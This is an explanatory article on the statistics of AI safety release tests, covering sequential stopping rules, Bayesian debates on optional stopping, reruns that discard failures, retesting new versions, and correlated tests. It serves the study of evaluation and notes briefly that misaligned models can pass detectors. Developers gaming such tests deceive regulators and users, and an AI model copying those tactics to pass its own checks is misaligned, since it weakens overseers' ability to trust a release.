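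They also give corrections for testing several abilities at once. Whether a developer needs one depends on the claim. If the developer releases the model only when every ability has been ruled out, a model with one of the abilities can be released only if that ability's own test wrongly rules it out, so a 5% error rate for each test is enough. If the developer publishes a list of ten absent abilities and wants at most a 5% chance of any mistake, each test needs a 0.5% error rate. This raises the boundary from 20 to 200 and the number of clean trials needed from 198 to 349.

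Sequential testing still needs many prompts when the limit on the failure rate is very low. Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts that compares a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. Even if all the answers are clean, the evidence for the lower rate grows by a factor of only about 1.3. Reaching a factor of 20 takes about 6,000 clean answers.

The trials must also be a fair sample of what a determined user could do. If the testers' prompts are poor, the model will keep failing at the harmful task, and the evidence of safety will grow just as fast as if the model lacked the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and a better stopping rule doesn't remove this limitation.

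### A release rule for AI-written programs

Cho and Sun, whose lower bound on false releases applies to reruns, also built an e-process for the draft-and-revise systems they study. Their software, a "wrapper," controls when a system releases an answer and limits the chance that it releases anything on a task it can't reliably solve.

Nobody knows how an automatic checker's scores behave on such tasks, so Cho and Sun collect wrong answers that the checker scored highly. For each new score, they calculate the share of this pool that scored at least as high, adding one to both the numerator and the denominator so that the share is never zero. The evidence rises when the share is small and falls when it is large. The wrapper releases the answer when the evidence reaches 1/α.

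They tried it on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model that wrote ten programs in turn for each problem. The checker used 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests decided whether a program was correct. The model never wrote a correct program for 30 of the 178 problems in the final evaluation. The table compares the wrapper with three simpler rules: releasing when the model seems confident, releasing when the score stays high and steady, and releasing after a single score that is extreme enough compared with the pool.

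| Release rule | Released, 30 unsolved problems | Released, 148 solvable problems | Wrong programs among releases on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| Steady high score | 23% | 93% | 3% |
| Single score, α = 20% | 7% | 99% | 3% |
| Single score, α = 10% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Wrapper, α = 20% | 3% | 80% | 0% |
| Wrapper, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Wrapper, α = 5% | 0% | 74% | 1% |

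The single-score rule cannot accept any program at the 10% level. In the pool, 24 of the 170 wrong programs passed every visible test, so even a perfect score has a share of (1 + 24)/171, or 14.6%. The wrapper can add up several such scores. On one problem, correct programs appeared from the second try onward, and the evidence grew from 1.5 on that try to 13.6 on the seventh, past the boundary of 10.

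These results are weak support for the guarantee, since zero false releases in 30 problems still allows a true rate of up to about 9.5%. The wrapper can also build up evidence for releasing wrong programs. In one worked example, a pattern-matching task, the model wrote a wrong program with a visible score of 0.967 ten times in a row, and each time the wrapper multiplied the evidence by about 1.185. The evidence reached 5.5 on the tenth and last try. Four more tries would have taken it past 10, and with α at 20%, where the boundary is 5, the wrapper would release the wrong program on the tenth try. The one false release at that setting did happen on the tenth try.

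The guarantee assumes that on an unsolvable task, the next score is no more likely to be high than a random draw from the pool, whatever has happened so far. A model that keeps repeating the same plausible mistake breaks this assumption, because after a few tries its next score is almost certain to be high. The wrapper then counts the same evidence many times.

### Audits that search for weak spots

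A tester looking for weaknesses chooses each new case based on the latest results, often with only 10 to 50 cases in all. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that such a sample can't estimate an average failure rate, because the tester picks hard cases on purpose. They instead test two hypotheses. The first is that the AI system meets a performance threshold on every group of inputs above a certain size (5% of all inputs in their experiments). The second is that the tester's search will find a group on which the system falls below the threshold within m cases.

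Evidence against the first hypothesis grows whenever the system does worse than the threshold allows on the cases the auditor has chosen. The system fails the audit as soon as this evidence reaches 20, which may happen at any time. But Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no test that stays valid at every moment can have more power to pass a system than its own error rate, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a weak group with the next case. Evidence for a pass can therefore start to accumulate only after the budget is used up.

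In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave an AI system a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who sampled by a fixed scheme often passed the faulty system. They then audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the kind of fact. The overall rate was above the 83% threshold, but an automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories and was able to reject the system.

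A pass depends as much on the auditor as on the system. Zhou and colleagues show that the two hypotheses become exact opposites only if the auditor is certain to find a weak group eventually and the budget grows without limit. If a developer hires a poor auditor, a pass is still statistically correct, but it is weak evidence about the system.

### When the guarantee fails

An e-process allows any stopping rule, but it still relies on assumptions about the data. Dependent prompts are the clearest violation of those assumptions, and they distort the binomial calculation too. If a developer asks each of 100 prompts twice and counts 200 responses, a model that gives the same answer both times and has a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance of producing no failures. The evidence then exceeds 20, so the error rate is 13% instead of 5%. Prompts that reword one another cause a milder form of this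 problem.

The prompts must also represent the population that the limit refers to. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the mix of prompts that a claim is about from the mix that the tester samples. If the tester draws prompts at random in the proportions expected in real use, one running total is enough. If the tester samples some categories more heavily, they must weight each result to correct for it, and large weights make the test slower. A separate guarantee for every category requires many more responses. In a simple case with equal categories, Hait finds that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of categories, so eight risk categories would take about eight times as many responses.

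A limit chosen after seeing the data also breaks the test. A developer who sees six failures in 400 and then declares a limit of 4% has arranged for the model to pass. Ramdas and colleagues describe the confidence sequence, which doesn't need a limit chosen in advance. It tests every possible limit at once and reports the ones the data haven't ruled out. With 95% confidence, the reported range contains the true rate at every moment. If the developer always bets that the true rate is a quarter of the limit being tested, six failures in 400 rule out a true rate above about 3.8%. The developer may publish that figure at any time, but it doesn't show that 3.8% is safe enough.

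General-purpose confidence sequences can be very wide. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses one to decide whether a model answers a question reliably enough to return its answer. At 95% confidence, the sequence's upper bound after 400 responses is 8.6 percentage points above the observed failure rate, so ruling out a 2% failure rate would take nearly 8,000 responses without a failure. The betting test needs 198 because it uses the fact that failures are rare when the failure rate is near the limit.

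Finally, the grader must not change during the test. Suppose an AI grader starts to miss a quarter of harmful responses, perhaps because its provider has updated it. A model with a true rate of 2% then appears to fail 1.5% of the time. Its chance of passing is about 11% within 400 responses and about 22% with no maximum, so letting the test continue makes the error worse. Cho and Sun derive a bound for this kind of drift in their own setting. If each step is off by a small probability ε, the error rate can rise by a factor of up to (1 + Mε)^T after T steps, where M is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the evidence.

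Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, test whether an update made a model better, worse or about the same. An AI judge predicts the result on every prompt, and people label a random selection of prompts, drawn with known probabilities, to correct the judge's errors. The error guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but people have to label more prompts when the judge is bad.

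But the number of labels needed depends strongly on which prompts are labeled. The usual approach rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. If the judge turned out to be wrong on one that was labeled, that result would count so heavily that the gambler has to keep every bet small. In the experiments by Zhou, Xie and Liu, this approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method instead labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

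## Does the reason for stopping matter? The Bayesian objection

Suppose developer A plans a safety test of 800 prompts and gets 9 harmful responses, which just passes the certificate rule at the 2% limit. Developer B tests the same model on the same prompts and gets the same responses, but looks at the results after the first 400. Those include 5 harmful responses, too many to pass, so B continues to 800 and passes. If the total had still been too high, B would have kept adding prompts until the model passed. A's test would pass a model exactly at the limit about 4% of the time, while B's method would be certain to pass it eventually. By the usual accounting, A may release the model and B may not, although they have identical data.

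Many Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as data arrive, find this absurd. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) tell of a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. The scientist then says that if the result had not been significant, he would have taken another 100. Planning to test twice raises the threshold to 2.18 standard errors, so the result no longer counts as significant. The scientist collects the other 100 and gets 2.1, which also falls short but would have been significant if he had not tested halfway. Had it been 2.2, the statistician would have needed to ask about a third batch, which depends on whether the scientist's grant is renewed, and the scientist ends up asking the funder not to renew it.

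### From the likelihood to the stopping rule

The Bayesian argument starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity. For a sequence of 800 responses with 9 failures and a true failure rate p, the likelihood is p^9 · (1 − p)^791. Under the likelihood principle, this function contains everything an experiment reveals about p. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that the principle follows from two milder assumptions, one of which is that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant.

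B's plan adds a factor to the likelihood for each decision to stop or continue. But B decides by looking at the responses so far, and the same responses lead to the same decision whatever p is. Each factor is therefore 1, and B's likelihood is the same as A's. If the likelihood contains all the evidence, the two developers have the same evidence. Berger and Wolpert call this the stopping rule principle.

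A Bayesian multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the belief held before the test, to get a posterior, the belief after it. With the same prior and the same likelihood, A and B reach the same posterior, so neither result needs correcting. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded in 1963 that experimenters can therefore stop when they choose. Berger and Wolpert quote their remark that many experimenters would like to be free to keep collecting data until they settle the question either way or run out of resources.

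The principle holds only if the decision to stop, which may depend on the data, carries no further information about p. Berger and Wolpert imagine a coin that lands heads either 49% of the time, with tosses about once a second, or 51% of the time, with tosses about once an hour. Someone who stops at the first toss after a minute and reports 60 tosses, but not how long they took, has left out the most informative fact. Similarly, a developer who stops a safety test because a colleague's private probing went well or badly has to add the private results to the data.

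The steps follow from one another, so an opponent has to reject the starting point, as Error Statistics (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, does. On this view, the significance level of a sequential trial is the probability of finding a nominally significant result at some stopping point, and a report that leaves out this probability misstates how well the data support the conclusion.

A release threshold arguably gives the error-rate side a second argument, which doesn't depend on how evidence is defined. A regulator sets a threshold as a rule for many developers and many models, and needs to know how often that rule will let a bad model through. Drug regulators ask for this even when they accept Bayesian methods. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's 2026 draft guidance emphasises simulating how a Bayesian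 design would perform and, where appropriate, adjusting it to a conventional false-positive rate. A company can agree an exception with the agency.

### Can a determined tester fool a Bayesian?

The statistician Peter Armitage put this question to Savage in a discussion published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and others, 1962). Armitage accepted that the stopping rule does not affect the posterior, and counted that against Bayesian methods. He said that if someone deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

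Savage replied with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. A tester draws balls, putting each one back, and wants the evidence for "mostly red" to exceed 10 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 3^(red − black), so the tester needs to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever doing so is 1/27, however long the tester continues. In general, the chance of ever reaching 10 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis is at most one in ten. The e-process is based on this bound.

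But Savage conceded that if the true value lies only slightly on the wrong side of the line, a determined tester is almost sure to convince you that it lies on the right side. He didn't regard this as a problem, because a person with a broad prior was confident from the start that the value wasn't that close to the line.

This concession is serious for the safety test. Suppose a Bayesian starts with the belief that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and passes a model once the probability that its rate is at least 2% drops below 5%. After n responses, that probability equals the certificate rule's p-value for n + 1 responses with the same number of failures, so the Bayesian is applying almost exactly the certificate rule. If the Bayesian checks after every response, a model at the 2% limit has about an 11% chance of passing within 400 responses and is certain to pass eventually.

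Savage would answer that under this prior only one model in 500 has a failure rate between 1.9% and 2.1%, so mistakes about such models hardly affect the average. But such models are probably more common in practice than the prior implies, because a developer who trains a model until it seems about good enough will tend to submit models near the limit. Berger and Wolpert allow for something like this when they note that a Bayesian may treat a peculiar stopping rule as a hint about what the experimenter expects, and change the prior accordingly. B's plan to continue until the model passes suggests that B expects a close result.

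If the model is clearly bad, waiting for a favourable result is a poor strategy. Similarly, Wagenmakers and Gronau write in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* that a researcher who hopes to see evidence for a false hypothesis is "likely to wait in vain".

### Right on average, or bounded for the worst model

A Bayesian who checks constantly and stops whenever the odds look good keeps one guarantee: if the true values are drawn from the prior and the data are generated from them, the favoured hypothesis is right in about ten of every eleven experiments that stop at odds of 10 to 1. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated this guarantee by simulation in 2014.

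*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated this simulation and agreed with the result. It then fixed the true value at a single plausible number instead of drawing it from the prior, as an analyst would to see whether the conclusions survive an imperfect prior. With a fixed sample size, the stated odds were somewhat off. When sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations, the stated odds were on average well above the true ones.

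The same thing happens on the safety test. Suppose a developer believes a model is either good, with a failure rate of 0.5%, or bad, with a rate of 3%, and that the two are equally likely. The developer passes a model once its results are at least 20 times as likely at a 0.5% failure rate as at 3%, so at most about one passed model in 21 should be bad. This holds if bad models do fail 3% of the time. The last column shows what happens if they fail 2% of the time.

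| When the developer checks | 0.5% model passes | 3% model passes | 2% model passes | Bad share of passes, if bad means 3% | Bad share of passes, if bad means 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at 400 responses | 86% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.2% | 5% |
| After every response, up to 400 | 94% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| After every response, no maximum | 100% | 5% | 28% | 5% | 22% |

The mistaken prior does little harm with a single look at 400, but with constant checking, a model exactly at the limit passes 28% of the time.

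The solution is to measure the evidence against the limit itself, as the betting test does, rather than against a typical bad model. De Heide and Grünwald note that a Bayes factor keeps its false-positive bound under any stopping rule when the tested hypothesis is a single value. When the hypothesis covers many values, they expect this to hold only in special cases. The betting test avoids this problem because its bound at the 2% limit also holds for every worse model. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), the corresponding bound on wrongly failing a good model holds only on average over the prior.

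De Heide and Grünwald also object that few people use priors they believe. The usual default for an unknown rate is Jeffreys' prior, which makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% about ten times as likely as one between 49% and 51%. They asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under this prior, and most refused.

Jeffreys' prior also changes with the stopping rule. Suppose a model has 3 failures in 400 responses. The posterior probability that the true failure rate is 2% or more is about 2.4% if the developer planned to collect 400 responses, but about 1.3% if the developer planned to stop at the third failure and it came on the 400th response. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so an analyst who uses this default prior violates the stopping rule principle. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone who would bet on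 the prior can fully ignore the reason for stopping. A developer who stands to gain from a release is a poor choice for that role, and a regulator has no obvious reason to accept the developer's prior.

### A discarded run is missing data

Even if a reader accepts the Bayesian argument, it does not justify rerunning a test and discarding the failures. The argument allows B to stop at any time because the likelihood includes all of B's responses. A developer who discards a failed run leaves some of the data out of the likelihood.

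Suppose five runs of 400 prompts give 10, 7, 9, 8 and 3 failures, and the developer reports only the last run. A reader who starts out believing that all failure rates are equally likely would conclude from that report that there is about a 4% chance the true rate is 2% or more. If the developer reported all five runs, with 37 failures in 2,000 responses, the same reader would put the chance at about 35%.

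The reader can partly correct for this without the missing counts. Three failures in 400 favour a 0.5% failure rate over a 2% rate by a factor of 6.5. But a model with a 0.5% rate fails the certificate rule only 14% of the time, while a model with a 2% rate fails it 96% of the time. Each discarded failed run the reader learns about therefore divides the factor by almost seven. One such run leaves it at about 1, which favours neither rate. Four leave it at about 0.003, or roughly 300 to 1 in favour of the 2% rate.

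Finally, suppose the developer reruns the test until the model passes and never reveals the number of attempts. Every model that can pass will produce a passing report, so the pass itself is not evidence either way. Only the number of failures in the passing run is still informative. Three failures, the most the rule allows, is typical when a bad model passes by luck, and it favours the 2% rate by about three to one. The same report from a developer known to have run the test once would favour the 0.5% rate by 6.5 to one.

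### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A tester can also stop for a reason that has little to do with whether the result is good, such as having a precise enough estimate. The psychologist John Kruschke explains on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2013) that stopping on extreme values biases both Bayesian and non-Bayesian estimates. Stopping once the estimate is precise enough does not bias them, unless the measure of precision depends on the value being estimated.

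*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) reports Kruschke's simulation of 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin. Stopping on a Bayes factor led to the false conclusion that the coin was unfair in just over 20% of sequences, while stopping on precision never did. The error rate was that high because the threshold was lax, and a Bayes factor threshold of 20 would have capped it at 5%.

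Kruschke's exception applies to failure rates near zero, where safety tests operate. Few failures make the estimate look precise, so testing stops sooner for a lucky model. The effect is modest. Suppose a developer starts from the same uniform prior, tests until the standard deviation of the posterior falls to half a percentage point, and only then applies the 5% rule. Testing stops after 197 responses for a model with no failures and after 396 for one with three, and both pass. A model with a fourth failure by response 396 is tested to at least 443 responses and fails. A model at the 2% limit passes 6.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a fixed test of 400 responses. If the developer instead stopped at the first pass, the model would be certain to pass. The error rate stays low because the developer applies the rule only once. A model with no failures already meets the rule after 148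 responses, but the test continues for another 49, which may reveal failures it had avoided by luck.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a tool called optstop that works this way (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). As a test runs, a Bayesian model estimates the success rate on each item and on each group of items, such as one AI model on one task. It combines information across items, so the estimate for an item with few results also draws on results from other items. By default, optstop stops testing an item or group when its 97% credible interval, the range with a 97% posterior probability of containing the true rate, is less than five percentage points wide. As a fallback, it stops when more data barely narrow the interval. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width,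 because one rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats. All 2,000 trials ran every time while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early and full results from the same run. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The early and full scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most, and the pooled analysis found almost no systematic bias. AISI's summary, *Optimal stopping*, adds that the tool logs each stopping decision so that others can check it.

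The savings are partly due to Pilditch's starting plan, which had a generous ten repeats of each item. Pilditch says that leaner designs would save less. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the safeguard for rates below 1% was never triggered there, though Pilditch tested it separately.

The method assumes that the results within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order. Inspect, the institute's testing software, can shuffle the items but doesn't do so by default. A model that changes during the test, or a tester who picks items according to earlier results, breaks these assumptions. According to Andrew Gelman's blog (2014), an analyst can ignore a data-dependent stopping rule only if the statistical model allows for change over time. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time.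 Pilditch therefore promises a narrow interval but not an error rate.

A developer could not use the default settings for a 2% release threshold. At a true failure rate of 2%, roughly 150 responses give an interval five points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time. Narrowing the interval to one point takes about 3,700 responses. The built-in model also can't represent a failure rate below 0.25% on any item, which rules it out for stricter limits.

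Pilditch lets testers centre the prior on a model's earlier results, and notes that this can end the test sooner. A developer who centres it on the failure rate they hope for gets a shorter test and, while there is little data, a lower estimate of the failure rate. An outside evaluator should therefore fix the prior before the first test response is collected.

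## Changing the model and testing again

A developer whose model fails the 400-prompt test can also change the model, for example by training it further, rewriting its standing instructions or adding a filter that blocks harmful answers, and then test the new version. Unlike a rerun, this tests a model with its own true failure rate, and the fix may have changed whether that rate is at or above 2%. If the old version gave 12 harmful responses and the new one gives 3, the developer is right to leave the 12 out of the count, since they came from a different model.

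A pass for one version doesn't carry over to the next either. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study AI data-analysis agents that developers keep revising. They cite an agent whose rate of wrongly announcing a discovery should be at most 10%. Replacing its model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised that rate from 8% to 78% on one benchmark.

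### The case for fixing and retesting

Engineers normally make a product reliable by fixing faults and testing again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defence systems, describes a routine called "test, analyze, fix, and test". Engineers test a prototype to expose its weak points, work out the causes, change the design and test it again. A shorter routine leaves out the final test, which shows whether the fix worked. On this view, it is careless to train a model to refuse requests for weapons advice and then not retest it.

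A rule that penalised every retest would also reward developers for testing only once, as late as possible, or for avoiding the prompts most likely to reveal a problem. Drug regulation has no such penalty. If a company rejects a batch of tablets because the mixing time was too short, it may correct the time and make another batch, which faces the same limits as the first.

But engineers use different tests for different purposes. According to the National Research Council, early development tests are mainly for finding defects, and later ones are for judging whether a system is ready for testing under realistic conditions. The council also describes acceptance tests, which are designed to make it unlikely that a defective batch is accepted or a good one rejected. It warns that systems often look much more reliable in development tests than in realistic ones, partly because some faults appear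 more often in real use.

### Three error rates

People who argue about repeated testing often mean different things by "the chance of a mistake". The false-pass rate per attempt is the chance that one unsafe version passes one test. Under the score rule, it is 15% for a model with a true failure rate of 3%. The campaign risk is the chance that a release campaign, across all the versions it tests, ends in the release of an unsafe model. The unsafe share is the proportion of released models that are unsafe, over many campaigns.

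The campaign risk can grow with each new version tested, even if every test is sound and uses fresh prompts. Sun and colleagues note that if every version is unsafe, the chance of approving at least one follows the rerun formula. Under the score rule, ten versions with a true failure rate of 3% give a campaign risk of 81%. This is a worst case, in which no fix works. If one version in ten is safe, with a true failure rate of 1%, some campaigns end with a safe release. The campaign risk is then 14% for a developer who will test only one version, 43% for up to five and 54% for up to ten.

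A user cares more about the unsafe share. Cho and Sun make the same distinction for systems that draft and revise answers. They call the failure rate among released answers the most user-facing measure of reliability, but their theory first limits the chance of a release on tasks the system can't solve, because that is easier to control. In release testing, the unsafe share depends on how many of the versions submitted for testing are unsafe, which the test doesn't affect and nobody outside the company knows. A regulator can limit the campaign risk without knowing that number by assuming the worst case.

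### How many released models are unsafe

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 versions, of which half are unsafe with a failure rate of 3% and half are safe with a rate of 1%. The score rule passes about 76 of the 500 unsafe versions and 490 of the 500 safe ones, so about 13% of the released models are unsafe. If 900 of the 1,000 are unsafe, the rule passes 136 of them and only 98 safe ones, and 58% of releases are unsafe. In general, if a share π of versions is unsafe, an unsafe version passes with probability a and a safe one with probability b, the unsafe share is

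π · a / (π · a + (1 − π) · b).

The table applies this formula to several ways of testing.

| How the developer tests each version | Unsafe share of releases, half of versions unsafe | Unsafe share of releases, nine in ten unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Score rule, one test | 13% | 58% |
| Score rule, must pass two tests with fresh prompts | 2% | 18% |
| Certificate rule, one test | 0.5% | 4% |
| Either rule, rerun until the version passes | 50% | 90% |

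If a developer reruns the test on each version until that version passes, they release every version, so the share of unsafe versions is the same among releases as among the versions tested.

The certificate rule does much better, but its 5% error rate doesn't mean that at most 5% of releases are unsafe. If the unsafe versions are only just above the 2% limit, each passes about 4% of the time, and a 1% model passes 43% of the time. Unsafe versions then make up 9% of releases when half of the versions are unsafe and 46% when nine in ten are. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee likewise limits how often their procedure releases a harmful model, but not the share of harmful models among those released.

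A test can be worth using even if many of the models that pass it are unsafe. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, imagines a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model, one that pursues aims the developer didn't intend, 90% of the time. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models. If it also passes 10% of misaligned ones, and the developer discards each model that fails and trains another with a new idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% without the test. A 50% chance would still be an alarming basis for a release.

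### When the attempt number matters

Suppose a developer announces that version 10 has passed after the first nine versions failed. If the versions are independent and readers know what share of them is unsafe, the nine failures are not evidence about version 10, and a pass on the tenth attempt is as strong evidence of safety as a pass on the first. In the nine-in-ten example, 58% of the versions that pass are unsafe, whichever attempt they pass on. Discarded runs of an unchanged model are different because they are evidence about the model that the developer releases.

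Successive versions of a model usually share training data, methods and most of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attempt number therefore matters, partly because earlier failures suggest that something is wrong with the whole line of models. It would be reasonable to treat the versions as independent if the developer trained each one from scratch with a different method.

For example, suppose a developer's training method is either good, so that half of its versions are unsafe, or poor, so that 90% are. A reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. Under the score rule, if the first version passes, the reader should think it 26% likely to be unsafe. If the first version to pass is the third, the probability is 39%, rising to 49% for the fifth and 57% for the tenth. It rises because each failure makes it more likely that the method is poor, and by the tenth version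 the method is almost certainly poor.

Scott and Berger (2010) explain the statistical principle in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, using the case of a researcher who searches many variables for the few that affect an outcome. If the analysis gives each variable a fixed 50% prior chance of mattering, testing more variables brings no extra penalty. If it estimates from the data what share of the variables matters, a long list of failures automatically lowers the probability it gives to the next apparent success. In their simulation with 10 real variables and 90 worthless ones, the analysis accepted 10 worthless variables with the fixed prior and none with the estimated prior. However, the estimated prior also missed some real variables. It gave one of them a 96% chance of mattering when the list contained a single worthless variable, but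 22% when it contained 90.

Versions in one line can also share a particular flaw that a fix fails to remove. Suppose a campaign starts with a 3% model. After each failed test the developer tries a fix, which has a chance f of lowering the true rate to 1% and otherwise changes nothing. The developer uses fresh prompts each time and continues until a version passes. The earlier formula for setting aside failed runs applies here, with useless fixes in place of excuses. If U is the chance that the released model is unsafe, and a is again the chance that the 3% model passes one test, then

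U = a / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − f)).

| Chance that each fix works | Released model unsafe, score rule | Released model unsafe, certificate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 42% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the fixes never work, the developer is just rerunning the test, though under the certificate rule the 3% model would need about 485 attempts on average to pass. Someone judging a pass on the fifth version needs to know how many attempts there were, what the developer changed, and why anyone expected the change to work.

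Shared ancestry can also reduce the number of lucky passes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image-recognition models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures that researchers had reused for years. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A set of models has fewer separate chances of a lucky score when their mistakes overlap more. By a standard calculation, the 50,000-picture test could be used to score about 257,000 models with 95% confidence that every score was accurate to within one percentage point. Allowing for the similarity raised that number about fourfold.

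This helps to explain a surprising finding that Mania and colleagues cite. When Mania's co-author Benjamin Recht and others built a new ImageNet test, scores fell, but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.

This offers safety testers limited reassurance, because when failures are rare, two models agree on most prompts whatever their flaws. Two models that each fail independently on 3% of prompts would still agree on 94% of them. The overlap between their failures matters more. If a new version fails on the same 12 prompts as the old one, reusing the test prompts gives it no new chance to pass. The count of 257,000 also assumes that the developer chose every model without looking at the test results. If developers choose each version in response to earlier scores, the largest error in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of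 versions, instead of the square root of its logarithm. For 100 versions, the factor is 10 instead of about 2.

### Searching among many candidates

A developer may have hundreds of candidates at once, because a training run saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it goes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search in which every candidate was slightly harmful, with a true drop of 0.0205 when the tolerance was 0.02. They tested each candidate on its own 2,048 examples, with a 5% error rate, and released any that passed. With 100 candidates, they released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the 5% among the candidates, so that each had to pass at 0.05%, the figure fell to 3.0%.

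The 97.5% figure implies that a single candidate passed about 3.6% of the time, so each test was working as designed. The correction reduces the campaign risk but doesn't change the unsafe share in this simulation, because every candidate is harmful and so every release is too.

The simulation also can't show how many good models a strict rule would reject, because its library contains no safe ones. Zhang and colleagues made the candidates' results independent, but they note that real checkpoints from one training run would resemble each other. That similarity would probably bring the uncorrected figure below 97.5%. They found that a developer can also avoid the problem by searching freely on separate development data and then giving the chosen candidate a single release test, which kept the false-release rate within its 5% target.

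Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, starts from the unsafe share instead. Pollanen imagines 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones, and asks how many automated tests a candidate must pass for 99% of the cleared models to be acceptable. Each test passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. If the tests make their mistakes independently, eight are enough, because an unacceptable model then has less than a one in ten thousand chance of passing them all.

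Tests' mistakes are seldom independent, because similar tests often miss the same flaw. Pollanen models this with a correlation between the tests' underlying scores within each group of models. The table shows how many tests a candidate must pass to meet the 99% target.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed, all passed | Acceptable models that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
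| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

In a second example, a team has 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are acceptable, and requires each to pass 12 tests. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects about 94% of the cleared models to be acceptable. If the true correlation is 0.4, only 62% will be acceptable, and the expected number of unacceptable models cleared rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Letting candidates fail one of the 12 tests has a smaller effect, lowering the share from 94% to 79%.

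These calculations use assumed error rates, not measurements of any company's tests, and the correlation is between tests, not between model versions. They are still relevant to reruns. Pollanen proves that, with a fixed number of tests and equal correlation in both groups, requiring more passes always raises the share of cleared models that are acceptable. Keeping the best of ten runs is the loosest possible rule, because it requires only one pass out of ten.

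A company could in principle check the unsafe share by running its tests on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Pollanen calculates that if there were 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, certifying the 99% target would take about 221,000 known unacceptable models, even if the tests cleared none of them and cleared at least 30% of the acceptable ones. No developer has nearly that many, so in practice the unsafe share will remain a matter of judgment.

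### Small losses that add up

The 2% limit stays the same for every version. A developer can instead compare each new version with the one it replaces and allow a small loss, which creates a different risk. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the FDA proposed letting companies update approved medical software under a procedure agreed in advance, without a separate review of each update.

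In one simulation, updates to a diagnostic program were judged by the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures swapped roles each time. Every update was therefore acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates made the program 1.25 points worse on both measures. After ten approvals, it would be 6.25 points worse on both, more than a single update was allowed to lose. Drug researchers call such a decline "bio-creep", and it occurred consistently when the policy compared each update only with the last approved version. Comparing each update with all previously approved versions prevented it.

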